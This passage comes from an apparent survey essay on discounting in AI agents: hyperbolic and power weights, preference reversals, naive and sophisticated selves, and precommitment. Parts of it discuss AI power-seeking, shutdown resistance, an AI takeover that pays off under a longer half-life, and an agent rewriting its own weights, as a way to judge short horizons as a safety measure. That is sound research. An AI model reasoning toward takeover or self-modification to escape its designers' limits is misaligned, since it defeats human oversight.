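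In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does too little to support the argument that AI systems will seek power. None of his objections depends on γ. He notes that an agent can resist shutdown without wanting to disempower humanity, and that keeping options open is compatible with harmless goals. He also questions what we can infer about a real agent from the number of rearrangements. For example, someone who helps an old woman across the street could in theory have had the opposite values, but it does not follow that they were lucky not to rob her.

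Another of his examples replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there, whatever γ is. Designers could then make an agent safe by offering it Dreamland instead of shutdown. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

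*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), also by Thorstad, makes a similar case against Krakovna and Kramar, arguing that an agent that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another kind, even if both goals fit its training equally well. This is a strong objection to treating all such goals as equally likely, especially for systems that learn from a wide range of examples. It matters less for calculations like Saklakov's threshold, where the reward is given and the only question is how patient the agent is.

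Power may be useful for most goals even without the discounted rewards that these theorems assume. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies agents that care only about final outcomes and finds some truth in this claim. But he shows that we often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goals. The claim predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In that case the stakes are also most likely to outweigh a discount.

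### Lengthening the half-life in stages

Hutter notes that an agent cannot consistently adapt γ as it goes along. This would be a problem for developers who start with a short half-life and plan to lengthen it as they come to trust the AI. Suppose the half-life is one day until day 30, when the developers raise it to ten days. The AI can collect 100 units of reward on day 30 or 150 on day 31. Before the change, it plans to take the 100, because a day's delay halves the value of the 150. On day 30, a day's delay reduces the value by only 7%, so it waits for the 150.

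The earliest selves have little at stake in this disagreement. Switching to the larger reward loses only about 0.00000002 units by the weights of day 0, but 12.5 units by the weights of day 29.

A month of good behaviour before the change is also weak evidence of how the AI will behave afterwards. Consider a takeover that would require sacrifices, take 200 days and multiply the AI's payoff by 2¹⁰⁰. With a half-life of one day, the payoff is worth 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the AI's ordinary reward, so the AI ignores the plan. With a half-life of ten days, the payoff is worth 2⁸⁰ times the ordinary reward.

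The developers could avoid the inconsistency by attaching the discount rates to dates, as in Rasmusen's example of the father. From the start, the AI would halve the weight for each day up to day 30 and reduce it by 7% for each day after that. It would then plan on day 0 to wait for the 150 units, and on day 30 it would still plan to wait. It would also remain short-sighted during the first month. On day 0, a reward of 1 on every day from day 30 onwards would be worth about 10⁻⁸ in total.

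But this requires the developers to choose the date before they know whether the tests will go well. If they waited for good results, the AI's behaviour would affect its own future weights, and the consistency theorems do not cover that case.

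## Hyperbolic discounting: reversals of preference as rewards come near

An agent with hyperbolic weights can abandon its plans even if nobody changes its settings. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example with weights of 1/(1+t), where t is the delay in days. On Monday an agent learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 units that day and 30 units on Wednesday.

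| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 |
| On Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 16 |

Both rewards gain value overnight, but the nearer one's value doubles while the later one's grows by half. By Monday's weights, the switch lowers the value from 10 to 8. An exponential agent would make the same choice on both days. It would take the 16 if γ = 0.5 and wait for the 30 if γ = 0.6.

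The example works for rewards that the agent can't trade for one another, such as meals or hours of rest. But an agent that can borrow and lend money at a fixed interest rate should discount money exponentially at that rate, whatever its weights. At 10% interest a day, 30 on Wednesday is worth about 27 on Tuesday. The agent should choose the 30 and borrow against it if it wants to spend on Tuesday.

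### When the preference reverses

Suppose the smaller reward is n steps away, and the larger one is x times as large and comes D steps after it. A hyperbolic agent prefers the larger reward if

x > 1 + κD/(1+κn).

When n is large, the right side is close to 1, so from far enough away the agent prefers the larger reward even if it is only slightly larger. When n is 0, the right side is 1 + κD. The agent therefore reverses its preference whenever x lies between 1 and 1 + κD, and it does so D/(x−1) − 1/κ steps before the smaller reward is due. For example, someone with κ = 0.2 who is choosing between $100 and $110 a day later plans to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when it is 10 − 1/0.2 = 5 days away.

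With unpleasant tasks, preferences switch the other way, from the earlier date to the later one. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, borrow an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, they are inclined to put it off. Under the formula, with κ = 0.015 per day, their preference switches about a month before 1 April.

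Miller and Yampolskiy think an advanced AI could easily have preferences of this kind. If its preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. If it gets its preferences from people, it may inherit their inconsistency, which is one reason to measure how language models discount. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because counting the possible discount curves gives little evidence about which ones training is likely to produce.

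### Quasi-hyperbolic weights

Economists often use a simpler curve that still produces reversals. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson popularised in 1997, a reward now has weight 1 and a reward n steps away has weight β·δⁿ, where β and δ are between 0 and 1. The factor δ works like γ in exponential discounting, and β is a single extra penalty on every delayed reward.

With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, the agent in the example values the two rewards at about 7.9 and 14.7 on Monday, and at 16 and 14.9 on Tuesday, so it reverses its preference as before. But with these weights a reversal can happen only when the smaller reward becomes immediate. Until then both values are multiplied by β, so the agent compares the rewards as an exponential agent would. With plain hyperbolic weights the reversal can come well before the smaller reward is immediate, as in the $100 example.

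The penalty barely shortens the agent's effective horizon. For β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, the weights add up to 50.5. The effective horizon is 68 steps, compared with 69 for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. An agent can therefore be strongly drawn to immediate rewards and still care about the distant future almost as much as a patient agent does.

### Almost no limit on concern

Plain hyperbolic weights have no finite sum and therefore no effective horizon. With κ = 1, the ten steps that begin ten steps from now have a total weight of about 0.67, and the million steps that begin a million steps from now have a total weight of about 0.69. If we divide the future into stretches that are each twice as long as the one before, each stretch counts about as much as the previous one, however far ahead we look.

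A steady stream of reward is therefore worth an infinite amount, even if it starts a million steps from now. The agent would give up any finite reward to secure it. It also couldn't choose between streams of 1 and 2 per step by comparing their totals, since both are infinite. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a version of this for continuous time, and show that the value stays finite if rewards have an upper limit and the hyperbolic weight is raised to a power above 1.

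Single large rewards also have far more influence under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting. A hyperbolic agent will wait up to (M−1)/κ steps for a reward M times as large as an immediate one, so its longest wait grows linearly with M, while an exponential agent's grows only with the logarithm of M. With exponential discounting and a half-life of one second, the AI that could make 10³⁰ paperclips by seizing the Earth would wait at most about 100 seconds for them rather than make one paperclip immediately. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 per second also halve in the first second, but with them the AI would wait up to 10³⁰ seconds, about two trillion times the age of the universe.

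Raising the weights to a power makes their sum finite but does not solve this problem. With κ = 1 and a power of 2, the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. They add up to about 1.64, and the present step accounts for more than half of that, so the effective horizon is one step, the shortest possible. Yet the agent would still wait about 10¹⁵ seconds, or 32 million years, for the 10³⁰ paperclips.

### An unknown but constant risk

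Despite the trouble they cause, hyperbolic weights can be a reasonable response to risk. A constant chance of dying at each step leads to exponential weights only if the agent knows that chance. In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens if the agent doesn't know it, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) applies his result to learning agents.

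Let λ be the hazard, the rate at which the agent dies or its reward disappears. If the agent knows λ, its chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). If it doesn't, it has to average over the values that λ might have. Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, so that small hazards are the most likely and large ones are possible. Its chance of survival is then

∫ (1/κ)·e^(−λ/κ)·e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+κt),

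with the integral running over all λ from zero upwards. This is the hyperbolic weight. It falls steeply at first because the hazard may be high, and slowly later because an agent that lasts that long is probably facing a low one.

An agent that survives to time s has therefore learned something. Bayes' rule multiplies its belief in each value of λ by e^(−λs), the chance of surviving that long if the value is correct, and rescales the result. The new beliefs are again exponential, but their mean has fallen to κ/(1+κs). The chance of surviving for a further time t is now

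(1+κs)/(1+κ(s+t)).

The denominator of this fraction depends only on the date of the reward, s+t, and the numerator is the same for every reward. These weights are anchored, so the agent keeps to its plans. With κ = 1, they are the weights k/t from Drouhin's example.

In the Monday example, the agent gives the 16 a 1/2 chance of lasting until Tuesday and the 30 a 1/3 chance of lasting until Wednesday, so it plans to wait. If both are still there on Tuesday, the 30 has a 2/3 chance of lasting another day. Waiting for it is then worth 20, which is more than 16, so the agent keeps to its plan. It would reverse its preference only if it forgot overnight that the rewards had survived, and so put that chance at 1/2.

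The same arithmetic kept Millner and Heal's group consistent. An agent may start out unsure whether its chance of surviving each step is 0.9 or 0.5. As it survives, it should raise its belief in 0.9 by exactly as much as the patient member's share grew.

If each step's hazard is a fresh draw from the same distribution, the agent learns nothing about later hazards by surviving. Its chance of surviving any one step is 1/(1+κ), so it should discount exponentially with γ = 1/(1+κ). Neither kind of risk justifies restarting the hyperbola at every step. Restarting it makes sense only when the agent turns to a new problem with its own unknown hazard.

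Dasgupta and Maskin point out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean two things. One is being more patient in a distant choice than in a near one, which Halevy calls a failure of stationarity. The other is changing one's mind about a single choice as it comes closer, which is a failure of time consistency. Sozou's model explains only the first. Dasgupta and Maskin also argue that in his model people should become more determined to keep to their plan as time passes. That seems slightly too strong, because by the formula above, surviving raises the values of both options by the same factor, so the preference neither weakens nor reverses.

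#### Agents that learn under unknown risk

Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic weights in a simple environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths and follows it until it reaches the reward at the end or dies. Path i is i² steps long and leads to a reward of i, so path 10 takes 100 steps and leads to a reward of 10. Each episode has its own hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05.

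An agent with hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.05 estimated the values of the paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the right path but got the values of the others wrong, such as path 10, which it valued at about 0.8 when the true figure was about 1.7. When Fedus and colleagues drew the hazards from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's advantage nearly disappeared, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266 for the exponential agent.

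The agent makes only one choice per episode in Pathworld, so it never has an opportunity to change its mind. Schultheis and colleagues criticise the method for giving the agent a fixed policy that ignores how much time has passed. Their own method uses the chance of survival given that the agent has survived so far, so the best action in a given situation can depend on the time. An agent that faces an unknown hazard therefore needs to keep track of time, as an agent with a deadline does.

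Fedus and colleagues also trained an agent on 19 Atari games, and it beat a strong standard agent on 14 of them. The agent approximated hyperbolic weights by learning values for many different γ at once. An agent that learned all of these values but acted on an exponential one did about as well, so the improvement did not come from the hyperbolic weights.

### Reversals without a conflict

Other kinds of uncertainty can make a consistent agent change its mind, even if an unknown hazard cannot. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but should ripen later. Either crop might ripen early, and crows might eat it first.

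Suppose the raspberries provide 100 calories and are due on day 10, while the blackberries provide 150 and are due on day 20. Crows arrive at a rate of 10% a day. Judged at the start, each kind of berry has a 4% chance of ripening on any given day before its due date. By Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the raspberries are worth about 47 calories at the start and the blackberries about 56, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 9, the raspberries are worth about 91 and the blackberries about 78, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

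Much of the blackberries' appeal was the chance that they would ripen early, and by day 9, nine days of that chance have passed. The raspberries lose less appeal, because they are due the next day anyway. The switch is a response to news, so the bird could have planned it from the start and would have no reason to prevent it. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution has turned this pattern into an urge. An animal with that urge becomes inconsistent when rewards always arrive on time, as they do in many laboratory experiments.

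Laibson, who had popularised the quasi-hyperbolic curve, later proposed another explanation that involves no conflict between selves. In Gabaix and Laibson (2017), *Myopia and Discounting*, the agent is perfectly patient but sees the future poorly. It estimates a future reward by imagining it, and its estimate contains random error. The variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t. A sensible agent trusts a noisy estimate less and relies more on what rewards of that kind are usually worth. If they are worth nothing on average, Bayes' rule tells it to multiply its estimate by

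D(t) = 1/(1+αt),

where α is the variance of the error at a delay of one step divided by the variance of the rewards themselves.

With α = 1 per day, such an agent reproduces the Monday example without discounting. On Monday, its estimate of the 16 averages 8 and its estimate of the 30 averages 10, so it usually prefers the 30. On Tuesday, it knows the 16 exactly, while its estimate of the 30 averages 15, so it takes the 16 more often than not. If it had known both amounts exactly, it would have chosen the 30 on both days.

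This agent would not pay on Monday to commit itself to a choice for Tuesday, because it will be better informed by then. Gabaix and Laibson think this may explain why people buy so few products whose only purpose is to restrict their later choices. But a naive hyperbolic agent wouldn't pay either, since it expects to keep to its plan. An agent's refusal to pay for a restriction is therefore consistent with both explanations, though willingness to pay would be evidence of a conflict between its selves.

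Other evidence can help to separate them. If poor foresight is the cause, an agent should become more patient in situations it understands well. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract task, but hardly at all when the same delays were part of a foraging task. Poor foresight can also make a delayed reward look better than it is, which no discount curve that falls with delay can do. For example, if visits to a city are usually worth 1, a visit worth 1/2 will seem more attractive the further away it is, because the agent's estimate moves closer to the average.

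Gabaix and Laibson's agent gives full weight to every date, but a researcher who inferred its weights from its choices would find a hyperbolic curve. The difference matters to anyone who wants to limit an agent's concern for the future, because better forecasts would make this agent's apparent short-sightedness disappear.

### A simulated procrastinator

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, compared several kinds of weights in a web-based simulator called AIXIjs. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required six steps of work in a row. Each run lasted 200 steps. The agent knew how its environment worked and planned by sampling possible futures, up to ten steps ahead in most runs. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from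 what the agent had planned one step earlier.

| Weights | What the agent did | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ up to 0.4 | always took the 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Exponential, γ of 0.6 or more | always worked | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | always took the 4, planning to work next | 792 | 200 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | took the 4 at first, worked later | 15,412 | 0 |

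With κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 once more and then work for six steps. It never started the work, and it earned less than a fortieth of what it could have. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a receding horizon also kept postponing its plan, but this agent did so even though its discount weights have no cutoff.

The formula does predict this pattern, but not at κ = 1.8. If the agent starts work now, the 1,000 is five steps away and has a weight of 1/(1+5κ). If it takes a 4 first, the weight is 1/(1+6κ). Starting now also leaves time for an extra 4 after the 1,000. Putting off the work is therefore better only if

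4 + 1,000/(1+6κ) > 1,000/(1+5κ) + 4/(1+6κ),

which simplifies to κ > 8.1 or so. At κ = 1.8, starting at once is worth about 100 and putting it off about 89, so the agent should have started at once. Even if the large reward arrived one step later than this calculation assumes, κ would have to be above about 5.8.

The other hyperbolic results don't fit the formula either. Lamont and colleagues tested values of κ from 1 to 3, all of which should have made the agent work from the start. In the full paper, they report that the agent took the 4s when κ was below 1.8 and worked when κ was above it. That is backwards, because a smaller κ makes an agent more far-sighted. In the shorter conference version, they report the opposite, which makes more sense but still puts the threshold in the wrong place. No value of κ should make the agent plan to take the 4s indefinitely, because working from the next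 step onwards always looks better than never working.

The planning method may have caused this. Its settings needed tuning for each kind of weight, and Lamont and colleagues warn that other versions of the software may need different settings to reproduce the hyperbolic results. The experiment illustrates endless procrastination well, but it doesn't reliably show how steep the weights must be to cause it.

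### Power discounting

The agent in the last row of the table uses power discounting, with anchored weights of t^(−β). (This β is unrelated to the one in quasi-hyperbolic discounting.) The agent keeps to its plans but becomes more patient with age, because the same delay is a smaller proportion of a later date. A one-step delay doubles the date at step 1 but raises it by only 1% at step 100.

Suppose β = 2, and the agent can have 16 units at one step or 30 at the next. It waits if 30/16, or 1.875, is greater than the ratio of the earlier step's weight to the later step's. If the rewards come at steps 2 and 3, that ratio is (3/2)² = 2.25, so the agent takes the 16. If they come at steps 3 and 4, the ratio is (4/3)², or about 1.78, so it waits. The agent makes different choices at different ages, but its preference between rewards at any two given dates stays the same from the first step on.

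At step k, the effective horizon is about k × (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) steps. A smaller β makes it longer:

| β | Effective horizon at step 10 | Effective horizon at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 4 | about 410 |
| 2 | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1.5 | about 30 | about 3,000 |
| 1.1 | about 10,000 | about 1 million |

An unknown hazard can also justify these weights. Schultheis and colleagues represent beliefs about the hazard with gamma distributions, a more flexible family that includes the exponential distributions. For a suitable gamma distribution, the chance of surviving to step t is exactly t^(−β), and an agent that has reached step k expects a hazard of β/k. With β = 2, the expected hazard is 0.2 per step at step 10 and 0.02 per step at step 100.

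In the AIXIjs experiment, the power agent took the rewards of 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated for a while, and by the end always worked for the reward of 1,000. Its total of 15,412 fits 15 of the large rewards and 103 of the small ones. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to a growing horizon. The change is in the right direction, but its timing again doesn't follow from the formula. With β = 1.01, a reward of 1,000 at step 6 counts for about as much as 164 at step 1, while six rewards of 4 starting at step 1 count for less than 10, so the agent should have worked from the start. For the change to come around step 100, β would have to be roughly 100.

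Power discounting avoids the reversals, but it limits concern for the future only early in the agent's life, and even then a large enough reward can justify a long wait. With β = 2, the agent will wait for a reward 1,000 times as large as an immediate one for up to about 300 steps at step 10 and about 30,000 steps at step 1,000. Power discounting also fails the condition in *A Model-Free Universal AI* for a horizon that stays bounded for life, because the proportional drop from each weight to the next shrinks towards zero.

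A designer could keep the agent short-sighted by resetting its clock to 1 at every step. A reward n steps away would then always have weight (1+n)^(−β), which is the hyperbolic weight with κ = 1 raised to the power β, so the reversals would return. The power curve has the same shape as this hyperbola and differs only in that the agent keeps counting from a fixed date instead of starting again at every step. An agent that could rewrite itself might make the opposite change and freeze its hyperbolic weights on the day it does so.

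## When an agent foresees that its later selves will disagree

An agent that cannot change its weights, but knows which weights its later selves will use, can predict when they would abandon its plan and choose an option that does not depend on their cooperation. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action for its own step and ranks the resulting reward streams by its own weights.

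### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and get nothing afterwards, or take a reward of 1 and go on. If it goes on, it chooses again at step 2, where it can take 3 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and get 3 at step 3. The first self weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. The second self weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

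| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent goes on, because it expects its second self to carry out the plan worth 9. The second self takes the 3 instead, and the first self values the resulting stream at only 5. A sophisticated agent works backwards. It sees that its second self would take the 3, so going on is worth only 5, and it takes the 4 for a value of 8. A precommitted agent can bind its second self to the original plan, so it goes on and gets the 9.

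The sophisticated agent's first self cares as much about step 3 as about step 1. It takes the early reward of 4, a choice that looks short-sighted, only because it cannot rely on the second self.

Strotz had already described precommitment and planning around one's later choices. In 1968 the economist Robert Pollak clarified the difference between naive and sophisticated agents. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari studied the problem as a game between selves in 1973, and Laibson's 1997 work on saving made such games a standard tool in economics.

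### Plans that no self would change

Working backwards requires a last step to start from. Without one, the agent needs another way to tell which plans its later selves will keep. Game theorists use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy where no self, after any history, could do better by its own weights if it changed its action while the other selves kept to the policy. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) describes each self, together with its history, as starting a new game in which the policy must still be an equilibrium.

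The policy must also specify what later selves would do in histories that never happen. If the first self takes the 4, the second self has nothing to decide. But the first self takes the 4 instead of going on because the second self would have taken the 3, so the policy must include that choice.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists, under the assumptions that guarantee a best plan. They first shorten the environment by setting all rewards after some step T to zero, and work backwards from T to find an equilibrium. They repeat this for ever later values of T. Because the agent has finitely many possible actions at the first step, infinitely many of these equilibria must agree on that step. Infinitely many of those must also agree on the second step, and so on. The resulting policy is an equilibrium of the full environment. If some self could gain by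 departing from it, that self could also gain in a shortened environment with a late enough cutoff, because the rewards after the cutoff would add almost nothing.

#### More than one equilibrium

The theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. In the waiting task, where stopping brings 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, an agent with a two-step window has two equilibria, stopping at every odd step and stopping at every even step.

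Suppose the selves at odd steps stop. A self at an even step then waits, because its window includes the larger reward that the next self will collect. A self at an odd step stops, because the next self would wait and any later reward would fall outside the window. The agent therefore stops at step 1 for a reward of 1/2. If the selves at even steps stop instead, the same reasoning leads the agent to stop at step 2 for 2/3. Either way, it doesn't delay forever as the naive agent does.

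With a window of H steps there are H equilibria of this kind, and in each the agent stops within the first H steps. The first self most prefers to stop at step H, which is what it would have planned naively.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose the better equilibrium because it moves first. But it can only wait, and what the second self then does depends on what it expects from the third. If every self expected the next one to stop, the agent would again wait for ever. Lattimore and Hutter note that researchers have hardly studied how selves would settle on an equilibrium, and see this as another reason to use consistent weights. A designer could also settle which equilibrium the selves follow by building one rule into all of them, such as "stop at even steps", because no self would gain by breaking it alone.

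#### Selves that cannot tell the date

Such a rule works only if the agent knows which step it has reached. Suppose a job takes 3 units of effort today, each day's delay adds another 2, and the agent counts all later effort at half its size. Doing the job today counts as 3. Doing it tomorrow counts as half of 5, or 2.5, and doing it the day after counts as half of 7, or 3.5. The agent would most like to do the job tomorrow, but would rather do it today than in two days.

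If the agent can't tell one day from another, neither always doing the job nor never doing it is an equilibrium. Today's self would leave the job to tomorrow's if later selves always did it at once, and would do it now if they never did. There is an equilibrium in which each day's self does the job with probability 2/3. Waiting then means an average delay of one and a half days, with a loss of 3 from the delay and 3 from the job. Today's self counts these future losses at half, which makes waiting as bad as the loss of 3 from doing the job today, so no self gains by changing the odds.

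Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* that a randomised equilibrium of this sort exists for a wide range of discount weights with a finite sum, if the agent can be in finitely many situations. An agent that discounts exponentially never needs to randomise, because some fixed rule always does at least as well. Cao and Wang (2026) extended the existence result in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* to an infinite list of situations and to rewards without an upper limit.

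Finding an equilibrium can be harder than proving that one exists. An obvious method is to start with any policy, work out each self's best response to it, and repeat with the resulting policy. In the job example, this method switches for ever between "do it now" and "wait". Cao and Wang smooth the responses by giving the agent a small reward for randomising. They proved that the smoothed method converges if the agent discounts strongly enough, but found a case with weaker discounting in which it alternates between two policies.

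When an agent has infinitely many options, Strotz's method of planning around later choices may not be well defined. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows this by building on an example of Peleg and Yaari's. *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2022) studies people who decide how much of their wealth to spend. It proves that an equilibrium exists if they have quasi-hyperbolic weights, even if the return on savings is certain. For more general weights, the proof assumes some uncertainty about the return, because without it an equilibrium sometimes doesn't exist.

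### Choices that no discount weights explain

Lattimore and Hutter showed that it can be impossible to describe a sophisticated agent as an ordinary agent with different weights. In their proof, chance sends the agent into one of two versions of the first example. One version is unchanged, and the other reduces the tempting reward from 3 to 1. In the reduced version, the later self has no reason to break the plan, so the earlier self passes up the 4 and gets rewards of 1, 1 and 3.

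To produce both choices, a single set of weights would have to rank 4, 0, 0 above 1, 1, 3 in one version and below it in the other. The sophisticated agent can make both choices because it also considers how the tempting option would affect its later self, even though it doesn't take that option in either version.

Foresight can also make an agent respond strangely to incentives. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes an agent that counts present costs double and gets a reward only if it finishes a task. Starting the task costs 3. After that, the agent can finish at once for 3, or wait one step and finish for 5.

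- If the reward is 9, the agent would give up after waiting, because paying 5 would feel like paying 10. The middle self therefore finishes at once. To the first self, the whole task feels like 6 + 3 = 9, so it starts.
- If the reward is 10, the agent would be willing to finish late, so the middle self would wait. The first self now expects a cost of 6 + 5 = 11 and does not start.
- If the reward is 11, it starts again.

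Raising the reward from 9 to 10 stops the agent from working at all. People who set rewards for such an agent could easily misread this as the agent not wanting the larger reward.

### When foresight helps and when it hurts

Kleinberg and colleagues also compared naive and sophisticated agents across every task of this kind. Suppose an agent counts present effort double and has to write a report. The report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday the work feels like 2, so a naive agent plans to do it on Friday for 1.5. On Friday it feels like 3, so the agent puts it off again and does it on Saturday for 2.25. A sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that it would put the work off on Friday, so it compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report that day.

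If the report is due on Friday, however, both agents wait until then and pay 1.5, because the sophisticated agent is still biased even though it knows about its bias.

Over a longer period the difference is much larger. If there are ten days and the cost grows by half each day, the naive agent waits until the last day, when the cost is about 38, while the sophisticated agent does the work on the second day, when it is 1.5.

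If an agent counts present costs b times as heavily as later ones but foresees its later choices, its total cost is at most b times the lowest possible. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, assuming that this limit holds from every position the agent might reach next. If the agent takes the first step of the cheapest path, that step seems b times as costly as it is, and the rest of the task costs at most b times the minimum from there. This option therefore seems to cost at most b times the lowest total. The agent chooses an option that seems no worse, and its real cost is never higher than it seems. A naive agent's excess cost can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

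An agent that overestimates its own bias has a similar guarantee, with its estimate in place of b. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that an agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive one in the worst case. An agent that relies on foresight should therefore err towards overestimating its bias, at least when it is trying to keep costs down.

When an agent is collecting rewards, foresight can leave it worse off. Suppose it can collect only one reward, which is 1 at step 1 and grows by half at each step to about 38 at step 10, and it counts present rewards double. If it reaches step 9, it will take the reward then, because growth of a half does not make up for the doubling. A sophisticated agent foresees this at step 8, so it compares the reward at step 8 only with the one at step 9, and takes the reward at step 8 for the same reason. The same reasoning applies at every earlier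 step, so it takes 1 at step 1. A naive agent keeps expecting to wait for the 38 until step 9, when it takes about 26.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the largest possible total, while a sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small share. False confidence helps the naive agent here because it keeps the agent waiting for a reward that is worth the wait.

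An agent may also become sophisticated by watching itself. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, describe a naive agent that faces the same problem repeatedly and assumes each time that its later selves will act as they did in the last round. They prove that, if the problem has a last date, the agent reaches the sophisticated plan in fewer rounds than there are steps. In the example with growing rewards, it stops at step 9 in the first round and one step earlier in each subsequent round. Each round of learning reduces its reward by a third, and after eight of them it receives a reward of 1.

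### Does a moving horizon survive foresight?

Cohen and Elliott chose to study naive investors because they thought foresight would make a moving horizon pointless. An investor who wants to predict tomorrow's choice has to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is a day later than today's. They conclude that the investor may as well use the later horizon directly. But tomorrow's self must also predict the following day's choice, which moves the horizon out another day, and repeating the argument leaves effectively no limit.

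The argument assumes that an agent that considers tomorrow's horizon also adopts it. But an agent can use a reward to predict what its later self will do without giving that reward any weight. In the waiting task, the first self must know about the reward of 3/4 at step 3 to predict the second self's choice, but it still values only what happens at steps 1 and 2. In both equilibria the agent stops by step 2, whereas with an unlimited horizon it would have no best plan.

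Cohen and Elliott's own numerical example also goes against the argument. An investor can buy an asset and hold it for up to three days, but cannot buy it back after selling. The risk-adjusted value of holding it is about 0.19 on the first day, −2.68 on the second and 2.97 on the third. The investor always looks two days ahead.

A naive investor buys, intending to sell after one day. The next day, the horizon includes the third day's gain, so the investor keeps the asset. A sophisticated investor, who also looks two days ahead, foresees this and values buying at 0.19 − 2.68, or about −2.49, and so stays out. With a horizon of all three days, buying would be worth about 0.47 and the investor would buy. Foresight therefore leads to a different choice than a longer horizon would.

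Cohen and Elliott are right that the investor has to predict further and further ahead. Suppose the waiting task ends at step 1,000, with no reward for stopping later. The self at step 1,000 stops, so the self at step 999 waits for it, and the self at step 998 stops. This pattern alternates all the way back, so the first self waits and the agent stops at step 2. If the task ends at step 1,001 instead, the agent stops at step 1. Moving the end by one step changes what the first self does, even though that self gives no weight to anything after step 2.

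A firm that uses a short horizon because it can't forecast any further will have serious difficulty foreseeing its later selves' choices, since that requires the forecasts it lacks. If a designer instead uses the horizon to limit what an agent cares about, foresight doesn't remove that limit. But the agent's present behaviour can still depend on distant events, so someone who controls those events could influence what it does now.

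### Paying to bind a later self

A sophisticated agent has a reason to give up some reward to bind its later selves. In the first example, binding the second self raises the first self's value from 8 to 9. Since the first self gives step 1 a weight of 2, it would sacrifice up to half a unit of its reward at that step to do this. It could also destroy enough of the tempting reward to bring it from 3 to below 2, so that the second self prefers to carry out the plan. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning because they expect to be weaker in the evening.

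The second self gains too, because the restricted plan is worth 6 to it. Without the restriction, the first self would take the 4 and leave the second with nothing. The second self would therefore agree to the restriction if it could make a binding promise in advance.

An agent can gain a lot by giving up a few options. In the example of the growing rewards, it only needs to remove the option of stopping at step 9. The self at step 8 then has to choose between its own reward and one at step 10 that is 2.25 times as large, so it waits. All the earlier selves wait too, and the agent collects about 38 instead of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in any reward-collecting task of this kind, removing a small fraction of the available moves can greatly improve the worst-case guarantee for a sophisticated agent.

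An agent may give up less by threatening its later self with a penalty than by removing an option. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who wants to play video games today and clean their room tomorrow, but expects to put off the cleaning again. They could clean half the room now, or promise to pay their roommate $1,000 if the room is not clean tomorrow. If the promise works, they play today, clean tomorrow and pay nothing.

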